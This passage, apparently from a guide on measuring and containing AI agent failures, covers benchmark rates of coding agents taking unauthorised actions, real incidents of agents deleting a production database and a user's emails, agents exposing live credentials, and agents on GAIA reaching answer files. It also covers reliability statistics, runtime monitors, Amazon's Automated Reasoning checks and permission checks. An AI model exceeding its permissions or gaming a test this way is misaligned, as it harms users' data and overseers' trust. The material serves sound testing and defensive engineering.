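Developers therefore have good reason to state the limits explicitly, although the benefit may be smaller in practice. In the larger set of scenarios, where the researchers also varied several other features, the difference for GLM 4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. A test that spells out the limits when real users don't will make the agent look safer than it is.

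The choice of agent product had an even larger effect. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each combination of product and model took an unauthorised action.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM 4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
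| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent across products. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to its asking before it continues, while the other three products go ahead by default. Asking first didn't reduce the number of tasks OpenHands completed. The researchers disabled permission gates for the tests, so Claude Code's figures don't show how it performs with its usual checks on.

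AuthorizationBench found much less difference between frameworks. OpenHands had a rate of 18.1 per cent, and the other two had rates of 19.7 and 19.6 per cent. The two studies used different tasks and set up the products differently, so a developer can't assume that OpenHands will be safer in every setting. Asking before acting is more likely to explain its results in the earlier study than anything else about the product.

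The rates in the table are probably somewhat too high. A human reviewer checked a sample of 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the scoring program had marked as unauthorised were acceptable. All these false alarms involved one type of scenario.

A follow-up study, *SNARE* (2026), searched for harmless requests that were likely to make coding agents exceed their permission. The agents did so in 19.5 per cent of 10,000 runs, close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2 per cent. This doesn't confirm that agents exceed their permission in one in five everyday runs, because the study deliberately looked for requests that cause problems.

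### Forbidding an action or making it impossible

Telling an agent not to delete something makes deletion less likely. Removing its permission to delete makes the command fail, whatever the model writes. The difference matters more as the agent does more work. If an agent obeys a ban 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that it breaks the ban at least once in 1,000 independent opportunities is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

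If the agent's database account can only read data, the database rejects every attempt to delete data. Compaction, a badly worded prompt or a new model version won't change that.

Replit now uses this approach. According to its current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. It can usually view live data, but only through a read-only copy. This protection would probably have prevented Lemkin's loss even if he had given no warnings.

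The agent can still affect live data indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and Replit applies such changes to the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user who approves without reading could still lose data. If an app uses another company's database, its developer would need to restrict the agent's access to that database separately.

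An agent may also get around limits on its own account if it can read a file that contains an administrator's password. In one SNARE scenario, the user asked only to move data from an old database to a new format, and all four of the agents shown exposed live credentials.

Yue's agent only needed to read her email and make suggestions, so she could have given it read-only access. She would then have had to delete the emails herself, or use separate software that deleted each one after she approved it.

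Developers can't remove an ability that the task requires. A shop assistant has to write replies, so it will always be able to write "We will refund you". But it doesn't need access to the payment system to answer questions about kettles. Without that access, it might still promise a refund that the shop has to deal with, but it couldn't send the money.

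## The Princeton study: testing agents by repeated runs

Summer Yue's email agent worked well for weeks before it deleted her messages. A developer whose agent has a similar record needs to know how much that record proves. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied this by giving agents the same tasks several times, both unchanged and under slightly worse conditions. An earlier preprint contained an error that made the agents look less consistent than they were, which the version published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, corrects.

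### Fifteen models and two sets of tasks

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku, came out in March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May 2026.

Some of the tasks came from GAIA, a test whose questions may require an agent to search the web, read a spreadsheet or run code. Each question has one short correct answer that a program can check. The team used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set.

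The others came from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer service test for agents with tools. A language model plays the customer. The agent has the company's policy in its system prompt and can look up and change records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the only outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, so the conversation can take any course that leads to the right changes. The Princeton team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

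Yao and colleagues also measured how much the policy in the system prompt mattered. Removing it cut GPT-4o's success rate from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent on airline tasks, but only from 61.2 to 56.8 per cent on retail tasks. The retail rules are closer to common sense, so the model often did the right thing without being given them. A developer who tests only such rules will learn little about how well the system prompt controls the model.

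Rabanser and colleagues planned five runs of every task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, so that server arithmetic and not sampling would cause most of the variation. They then changed the conditions in three ways:

- *Wording.* GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One GAIA question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
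- *Faults.* The test software made 20 per cent of tool calls go wrong, for example by timing out or returning a server error.
- *Data formats.* The tools returned the same information with different field names, dates and times.

The fault test was milder than it sounds because, in the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times for the agent, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of recovery. All three retries fail in about 10 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would see a fault in only about one call in 50.

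### Four dimensions, with safety kept apart

The study divides reliability into four dimensions, which the team took from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same | Repeated each task unchanged |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Compared success rates with and without rewording, faults and new formats |
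| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Asked the agent after each task how sure it was, from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Had GPT-4o read the record of each run |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 per cent would still have an excellent average. They recommend treating safety as a requirement that an agent must meet, whatever its other scores.

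Even the separate safety score can look reassuring when a model breaks rules. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the model 0.96 out of 1, although GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about one run in 16. The score is 1 minus the share of runs with a breach multiplied by the average severity of the breaches, or 1 − 0.064 × 0.6.

### Scoring consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent's repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. The formula is

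C = (1/T) × Σ (2p(t) − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p(t) is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. If the agent always succeeds or always fails, the task scores 1. If p is 0.9, it scores 0.8², or 0.64, and if p is 0.5, it scores 0.

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

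The preprint divided a slightly inflated estimate of the variance by p(1 − p) instead of 0.25. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the result was more than 1 whenever the runs disagreed. This made the score negative, so the software replaced it with 0. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five got the same score as one that succeeded half the time, when it should have got 0.36.

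The corrected formula still scores agents too high when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and sometimes all five agree by chance. Its average score would be 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three, so scores from different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

An agent can also score highly for consistency while failing most of the time. In the GAIA results in Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the least accurate agent succeeded in 12.9 per cent of runs and the most accurate in 79.2 per cent, yet both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency. When an agent fails consistently, a developer can at least find the tasks it can't do and send them to a person.

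### The chance of succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues proposed a measure that only success can raise. Their pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks. If an agent solves a task in 90 per cent of independent runs, the chance that it does so eight times running is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An older measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. For this agent, it is almost 1 with eight attempts. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where software can test several attempts and keep one that works, but not customer service, where a customer can't choose a better attempt after the agent has cancelled a booking by mistake.

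A tester measuring pass^k over several tasks has to calculate it for each task and then average the results. Suppose two agents both succeed in 75 per cent of runs. An agent that always solves the same three-quarters of the tasks has a pass^8 of 75 per cent, while one with a 75 per cent chance on every task has a pass^8 of 10 per cent.

Real agents fall in between. In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 per cent of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25 per cent. If it had had the same 61 per cent chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2 per cent, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time.

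To estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded, testers divide the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, the estimate is 9/45, or 0.2, because the failed run is in 36 of the 45 possible groups of eight. This is lower than 0.43, the probability that an agent with a true success rate of 90 per cent succeeds in eight runs out of eight. Such an agent will sometimes succeed in all ten runs and get an estimate of 1, and over many repetitions its estimates average 0.43.

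*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer service agents in Southeast Asian languages, still uses pass^k, but divides it by the success rate for one attempt. The result is 1 if the agent solves the same tasks on every attempt, and falls as the tasks it solves vary more between attempts.

### What changed over two years of releases

Accuracy climbed steadily across the models Rabanser and colleagues tested, which spanned 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. Most of the reliability gain was on τ-bench. There was hardly any on GAIA, perhaps because browsing the open web leaves more room for runs to differ. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

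Outcome consistency, averaged over both sets of tasks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

Some comparisons between models rest on very little data. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency was 0.829, while Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 0.795. These scores fit a test in which each task was run three times, rather than the planned five, and results were mixed on five of the 26 tasks for GPT-5.5 and six for GPT-5.2. The difference in consistency is therefore due to one task. Accuracy rose much more clearly, from 60.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79.5 per cent for GPT-5.5.

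Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, although the faults were mild. The models differed more in how well they handled reworded tasks. On GAIA, their success rates with reworded tasks ranged from 66 to 100 per cent of their original rates. On τ-bench, rewording only slightly lowered the success rates of most of the leading models, probably because the tools allow only a few valid actions however the customer phrases the request.

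A steady success rate can hide changes in individual answers, as the totals in IH-Benchmark can. An agent with a perfect robustness score may therefore still treat some customers differently because of how they write.

Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, and Claude models generally did best. But on τ-bench, most models' confidence didn't help identify which tasks they had failed. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed some ability to identify their failures. A shop therefore can't yet rely on an agent to hand a task to a person when it is likely to fail.

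The newest models also broke far fewer rules. The most common breach on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, such as charging or refunding too much.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do, and that other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. The study's safety scores depend on a language model's judgement. Running the agents at temperature zero may have made some look more consistent than they would be in products that use a higher temperature.

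They also ran each set of tasks with only one scaffold, or agent framework, and the choice of scaffold can greatly affect the results. Princeton University's *HAL*, a wider comparison of agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the CORE-Bench test after the scaffold was changed and some grading was corrected. The HAL team then declared the test solved.

### Whether greater capability will remove the problem

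Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability would make separate work on reliability unnecessary only if agents never failed, because they would then be perfectly consistent. They say today's agents are a long way from that. Until then, two agents with the same success rate can differ in how easily a developer can predict and contain their failures.

However, greater capability starts to improve consistency well before an agent succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds in 95 per cent of runs overall can't score below 0.81 for outcome consistency, no matter how its failures are distributed. Raising the success rate on a task from 90 to 99 per cent raises pass^8 from 43 to 92 per cent.

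How reliable an agent must be depends on what happens after it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that agents acting alone on high-stakes tasks must succeed 99.9 to 99.999 per cent of the time before their unpredictability stops mattering. At 10,000 tasks a day, that range runs from ten failures a day to one every ten days. They don't think agents based on language models are on course to reach it, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last. A person who checks an agent's work can catch mistakes, so an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be a useful assistant even if it is unfit to work alone.

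The study doesn't establish how quickly agents will improve. The newest model it tested dates from May 2026, so its results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. It does show that a higher success rate is not enough evidence that a new model is more consistent. Developers can test consistency directly.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues didn't use this definition because nobody can list every request a general agent will receive, and people can't agree on everything that would count as a failure. A shop can come much closer to a complete list of requests and failures for its own assistant.

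The shop should first write down what passes and what fails. For the rule "Never promise a refund", a reply could fail if a reasonable customer would read it as a commitment. "I'll pass this to our refunds team" would pass, and "You should have the money by Friday" would fail. The shop should settle borderline cases like these before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to excuse them.

If the agent can act, the test should check both the records it changed, as τ-bench does, and the steps it took. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still leave the database in the correct state.

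Programs can't recognise every way of promising a refund, so the shop may need a language model as a grader. The Princeton team told its grader to quote the evidence for each breach and listed things that weren't breaches, such as showing customers their own data. People should label a sample of replies, including plenty of known breaches, so the shop can measure how often the grader misses a breach and how often it flags a harmless reply.

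When failures are rare, even a low rate of false alarms distorts the result. Suppose the assistant breaks the rule in 50 of 10,000 replies, and the grader catches 80 per cent of breaches but wrongly flags 1 per cent of good replies. It will flag 40 breaches and about 100 good replies, so the measured failure rate will be 1.4 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. A person should read every flagged reply and a random sample of the others to look for missed breaches.

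### Repeating the runs and computing an interval

A single run of a test can't show whether a success was luck. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged the US standards agency NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of testing. NIST's draft had treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

Suppose the shop tests 200 different refund requests, and the assistant breaks the rule in six of them. The measured failure rate is 3 per cent, but another 200 requests would probably give a different figure. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result. For a measured rate p in n runs, a common formula, the Wilson interval, is

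[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Testers who calculate intervals this way will capture the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. Here the interval runs from 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. If 200 of the shop's daily conversations involve a real conflict over refunds, it should expect somewhere between three and thirteen broken rules a day.

### Comparing two versions

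Before changing the system prompt, the shop needs to know whether the new version is better. Suppose the old prompt fails in 12 of 400 runs and the new prompt in 6 of 400. The failure rate falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about half a percentage point worse to 3.6 points better, so the new prompt may not be an improvement. The shop would need about 1,500 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

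The shop can often use fewer messages if it gives both versions the same ones and looks only at the results that changed. Suppose eight messages go from passing to failing, and two go from failing to passing. If the edit had made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Ten tosses split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11 per cent of the time, so this result is a warning but not proof that the edit did harm. The shop should rerun those ten messages many times with both prompts.

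A regression test should also compare repeated runs of the old version. Xin and colleagues found with school mathematics problems that answers can change when only the server load changes, so the shop has to know how many changes to expect without an edit before it blames one. If it tests 20 edits that have no effect, about one will probably appear to have an effect at the 95 per cent confidence level.

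### Rewordings that should get the same answer

For many requests, a tester can tell that two answers should agree without knowing the right answer. For example, the assistant should make the same decision about a broken kettle however the customer words the request. The shop can write several versions of each request, run each version repeatedly and look for requests where the decision changes.

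The shop should also include pairs that ought to get different answers, such as a kettle bought last week and one bought three years ago. Otherwise an assistant that refuses everyone would pass. Comparing answers can't catch a mistake that the assistant makes with every wording, so the shop also needs tests with known answers.

Someone has to check that the rewordings keep the original meaning. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, written in a different style from the rewordings in their main tests, a passenger with three checked bags becomes one who will "have a few bags with me---three total". An agent could reasonably assume some of those are hand luggage and book the wrong allowance because of a flaw in the test.

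### What 300 clean runs prove

A simpler approximation to the interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), is misleading when a test finds no failures, because it gives a range of zero to zero, which implies that the assistant could never fail. It is better to find the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced a test with no failures.

If the true failure rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the limit for 95 per cent confidence:

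(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 300 clean runs the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is under 1 per cent. If the rate were exactly 1 per cent, all 300 runs would be clean only about one time in 20.

| Clean independent runs | Failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
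| 30 | Under 10% |
| 300 | Under 1% |
| 3,000 | Under 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Under 0.01% |

A failure rate just under 1 per cent would still mean nearly two broken promises a day if there were 200 refund disputes a day. Each tenfold reduction in the upper limit that testing can put on the failure rate takes ten times as many runs, so testing alone can't realistically support a target such as one failure in a billion.

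A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent for 300 runs. The shop would need about 475 runs with only one failure to support "under 1 per cent". If it edits the prompt to fix the failure, it has a new version and must start counting again, preferably with new messages, because the edit may have fixed only that failure.

### When the rule of three breaks down

The limit holds only for the kind of requests in the test. Suppose one customer in 20 is angry, but all 300 test messages are calm. The result supports a failure rate under 1 per cent among calm customers. If the assistant promised a refund to every angry one, its overall failure rate could be nearly 6 per cent. It helps to draw test messages at random from real conversations and to add tests for rare situations where a failure could do serious harm.

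The runs also have to be independent. If the shop makes up its 300 runs by sending ten messages 30 times each, it has tried only ten situations. An assistant that always passes or always fails a given message would learn nothing new from the repeats, and ten clean messages support only "under 26 per cent". A rough formula for less extreme cases is

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of repeats per message and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 30 repeats and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs are worth about 19, and the limit is about 15 per cent. AuthorizationBench suggests that such correlation is common, since its agents tended to exceed their permission on the same tasks each time. To limit the overall failure rate, the shop should run many different messages once each. It should save the repeats for measuring consistency and for messages where a failure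 would be costly.

If the grader misses failures, the limit will be too low. If it catches only 80 per cent of breaches, 300 clean results support a limit of 1.25 per cent at best. The rule also applies to checks of the grader. McCauley and colleagues found no disagreements between their grader and human labels in 300 replies, so its error rate was probably under 1 per cent, but only for replies like those in the sample.

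The test itself can also be faulty. Wrong answer keys in τ-bench made some agents look overconfident when they were right, while flaws in the GAIA setup could make agents look more capable than they were. The Princeton team reports that agents on GAIA could reach a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases went straight to websites that published them. The team found these routes when it audited the scaffold, and closed them for the final version of the study. A developer should read a sample of successful runs as well as the failures.

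Finally, the result applies only to the system that the shop tested. A new model, an edited prompt or a change to the tools can alter the failure rate. The company that serves the model may also matter, and OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* uses a later version of the airline test to compare providers running the same model. If the provider replaces the model after the shop finishes its 300 runs, the shop has no test results for the new one.

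## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks and other safeguards outside the model

Testing can put an upper bound on how often the shop should expect its assistant to break a rule, but it can't prevent individual breaches. A runtime monitor is separate software that checks the assistant's answers or actions while the product is in use, and it can sometimes prevent a breach by blocking or replacing those that fail. It runs outside the model, so it still works when the model ignores its system prompt.

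Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers language models to businesses through a service called Bedrock. In August 2025 it released Automated Reasoning checks, an ambitious safeguard that uses formal logic to test a model's answers against a company's written rules.

### From a written policy to a verdict

A company starts by uploading a document, such as a staff handbook or a returns policy. Language models turn the text into logical rules about a list of variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example:

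(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

The symbol => means "if... then". Under this rule, anyone who works full-time and has more than 12 months' service is eligible for parental leave. Each variable also has an English description, which the translating models follow when, for instance, they turn "two years" into 24 months. The company can then correct and test the rules before using them.

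Suppose a full-time employee writes that she has worked there for 18 months, and a chatbot tells her that she can take parental leave. The service checks the answer in two steps:

1. *Translation.* Several language models separately turn the exchange into premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true). If too few of them agree, the service reports that the text is ambiguous.
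2. *Validation.* A solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical statements true, looks for a case where the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. A full-time employee with 18 months' service who was not eligible would break the rule, so no such case exists and the claim is valid.

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, define the verdicts exactly. Here M stands for the company's rules, P for the premises and C for the claim:

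| Verdict | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P imply C | The claim must be true |
| Invalid | M and P imply not-C | The claim must be false |
| Satisfiable | M and P imply neither | The claim could be true or false |
| Impossible | M implies not-P | The premises contradict the rules |

The solver is most useful when several rules interact. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, when entry costs $37.50. After a 40 per cent discount, a $10 processing fee and 10 per cent tax, she would pay $35.75, so a chatbot tells her she can't afford it. But the park also sells credits worth $1 for 60 cents each. Using them cuts her discount to 25 per cent and raises the pre-tax price to $38.13. If she covers $15 of that with credits that cost $9, she pays $35.34 including tax. The solver found this case, while Claude Sonnet 3.7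 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

### What the solver proves

A "valid" verdict proves that the claim follows from the rules and the premises, and anyone with the same formulas could confirm this using another theorem prover. The verdict doesn't prove that the rules match the company's document or that the premises match the conversation, because language models translated both. AWS acknowledges that the translation of the conversation may contain errors.

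A rule can also be narrower than its author realises. Suppose the chatbot tells an employee with six months' service that she is eligible for parental leave. The rule above covers only people with more than 12 months' service and doesn't exclude anyone else, so the verdict is "satisfiable", not "invalid". To get "invalid", the company needs to add a rule that nobody else is eligible, even though a person reading the handbook would probably assume this.

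The checks take their premises from the conversation, so an employee who lies about her length of service can get a valid "yes". They also ignore details that have no matching variable. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the claim may pass. The service lists the parts of the text it couldn't translate, and developers need to treat that list as a warning.

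The service also only returns verdicts, and the developer has to write the code that withholds an answer. Without that code, a company's customers could still receive answers marked "invalid".

Translating a policy can expose problems in the policy itself. When An and colleagues formalised Ryanair's refund policy, one rule denied refunds to anyone who didn't take a flight that operated, and another granted them to passengers denied boarding. The verdict "impossible" showed that the translation had missed an exception. The policy was also unclear about whether passengers could claim for a five-hour delay if they had travelled anyway. Someone who knows the airline's intention has to settle that question, because a solver can't.

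### What "99 per cent" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for AWS, report much more mixed results. They checked 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times each, because the translations can vary. Two-thirds of the answers were correct. Nobody had corrected the automatically generated rules.

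| Method | Wrong answers approved, out of 558 | Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% |

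Soundness is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. With three translations, Amazon's checks recognised only 14.9 per cent of the correct answers, and their overall accuracy was 42.4 per cent.

The checks approved 179 answers, of which 5.6 per cent were wrong. Of the answers that Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking approved, 7.3 per cent were wrong, but it approved almost four times as many correct ones. Much of the checks' advantage in soundness therefore comes from approving fewer answers.

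Suppose the shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and 500 are wrong. At these rates, the checks would approve about nine wrong answers and 1,400 correct ones. The other 8,600 or so would need rewriting or human review. The real figures could differ, because An and colleagues made most of their wrong answers by mechanically altering correct ones.

They defend the low approval rate by arguing that wrong approvals do more harm in regulated industries, and that a model can use the solver's feedback to improve a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of valid answers from 9 to 46 per cent. But each rewrite also gives the checker another chance to approve a wrong answer. In another experiment, which allowed up to ten rewrites, soundness was only 89.9 per cent as judged by a panel of three models. The panel rejects many correct answers,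 so the true figure was probably higher.

Several hours spent correcting the rules for Ryanair's policy by hand raised the share of correct answers approved from 25.0 to 45.5 per cent and cut the number of wrong answers approved from two to none. However, the people who corrected the rules had already seen about two-thirds of the test cases. The test also included only 18 wrong answers, so at the 95 per cent confidence level used in the rule of three, the checks might still approve up to 15 per cent of such answers.

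Outside tests of the product are scarce. tecRacer, a consultancy that works with AWS, tried the checks on an invented insurer in *The cure?* (2025). One answer came back "valid" in one run and "translation ambiguous" in another. tecRacer calls the data identical, but the published questions differ by a word, "hold" in one and "held" in the other, so the different results could come from non-determinism or from sensitivity to wording. The service did not approve a wrong answer in either run.

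Research on similar systems confirms that translation is a weak point. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 50 reasoning steps that had passed a solver's check and found that four of the translations didn't match the original text. Newer models probably make fewer such errors. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which covers mathematical statements, estimated that 30 per cent of one agent's translations had the wrong meaning, but reviewers found errors in only 0.5 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's and 1.4 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's. The reviewers checked only translations that another model had rejected, so the true rates for those two models may be higher.

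### Safeguards for an agent that issues refunds

Checking an action is easier than checking prose, because an agent's request to a tool is already data. Suppose the shop lets its assistant issue refunds by submitting an order number and an amount, and a customer reports that a £40 kettle arrived broken.

The shop can start by constraining the output to a valid format. Before the software picks each token, it works out which tokens could continue a valid request and gives all the others a probability of zero. Suppose the next token should be the amount, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "forty", 0.3 to "40" and 0.1 to "400". If the format allows only digits, the software excludes "forty" and rescales "40" to 0.75 and "400" to 0.25. This prevents a malformed request but raises the chance of a £400 refund from 10 to 25 per cent. A correctly formatted refund can still be for the wrong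 amount or go to the wrong customer.

A permission check compares the request with the shop's records before the refund goes through. It can confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the shop hasn't already refunded it and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. This would stop the £400 refund, but it would allow a £40 refund for a kettle that the customer had dropped, because the records don't show who broke it. The check must get the customer's identity and the price from the shop's own systems, because if the model supplies them, the check may not catch its mistakes.

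In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many rules ordinary code can enforce in this way. Across three tests of agents for airline bookings, in-car assistance and medical records, code could enforce 93 of the 126 applicable rules (74 per cent). All but five of those needed only simple checks, fixed formats, confirmations or message templates. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents violated enforceable ones in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks. Enforcing them in code eliminated a large class of these violations. Agents still completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because a blocked agent gets an error message and can try something permitted.

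A check protects only against breaches of the rules it contains. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) looked at hand-written checks that covered 23 of the 88 rules in a medical-records policy. No run broke those 23, but 167 of 300 runs broke at least one of the others. The paper uses language models to translate more of the policy into permission rules, which brings back the risk of a faulty translation, though people can inspect the rules before use. *NOMOS* (2026) points out that some other systems also use a model during each check, for example to match the agent's data to the terms in the policy, so the model can make a new mistake each time.

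Spending limits restrict the damage when other checks miss something. With a limit of £50 per refund, 200 wrong refunds in a day could still cost the shop £10,000. A daily limit of £1,000 would cap the loss, but customers with genuine claims would have to wait once the agent reached it. A fraudster could also use up the day's allowance with small claims.

The shop can make refunds reversible by holding the money for 24 hours, so that staff can cancel mistakes. Similarly, Lemkin got his data back after the Replit deletion because the database still had earlier versions. A delay doesn't help with mistakes that nobody notices in time, and it can't undo a message that promised the customer the money.

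Human approval can catch errors that take judgement to spot. For example, a staff member can judge from a photograph whether the damage probably happened in transit. The approval screen should show the actual order and amount in the request, because a wrong summary from the model could mislead the reviewer. Ordinary code should trigger the approval step, because the model might fail to request it.

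However, reviewers get tired. Checking 200 refunds a day at two minutes each takes one person almost seven hours. Suppose four of the refunds are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors would miss one every two or three days, but one who has got used to clicking "approve" and catches only half would miss two a day. Requiring approval only for refunds over £50 would leave more time for each, but would let smaller mistakes through. The shop can also add a few requests it knows to be wrong, to check whether reviewers still notice.

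Finally, the shop needs a simple fallback for when a check fails. The software could withhold the refund, send the customer a fixed sentence and pass the case to staff. The fixed sentence can't contain an accidental promise. But the fallback only works if another check has detected the problem, and a customer with a good claim has to wait.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers used simple software to supervise complex software long before language models existed. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's slides, divides it into a complex, high-performance component, a simple, highly reliable component, and logic that checks for danger and switches between them. According to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, the architecture keeps the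 safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

For example, a fast but untested program can sort a list, and a short check then tests whether the items are in order and none are missing. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slower program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if the fast program is bad.

With a moving machine, the switch also has to happen early enough. Suppose a complex program steers a warehouse cart with a top speed of 2 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared. The stopping distance is

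v² / 2a = 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres

If the monitor checks the cart every half-second, the cart can travel another metre between checks, so the monitor must take over when the cart is still 3 metres from an obstacle. If the monitor waited until 2 metres, the cart could hit the obstacle even if the simple controller worked perfectly.

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, proposes similar monitors for language models in autonomous machines. They would check only the model's outputs and treat its reasoning as unverifiable. Ferrando warns that monitors that use a language model to make predictions may be too slow for driving or medical robotics. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test a system.

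Simplex needs a safety condition that simple software can check and a fallback that is safe when it is used. The refund agent has both, because code can compare an amount with an order and the shop can always delay a payment. The text of a reply is harder to check, because no short program can decide whether a sentence would mislead a customer. In other systems, a safe fallback is harder to find. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't stop and wait for a person.

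### Three answers and a vote

Another old design runs several versions of a component that do the same job and uses the majority result. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), researchers first proposed this for software in 1978, but the cost of writing each program several times largely confined it to safety-critical systems. Interest has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

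Suppose three versions each give a wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

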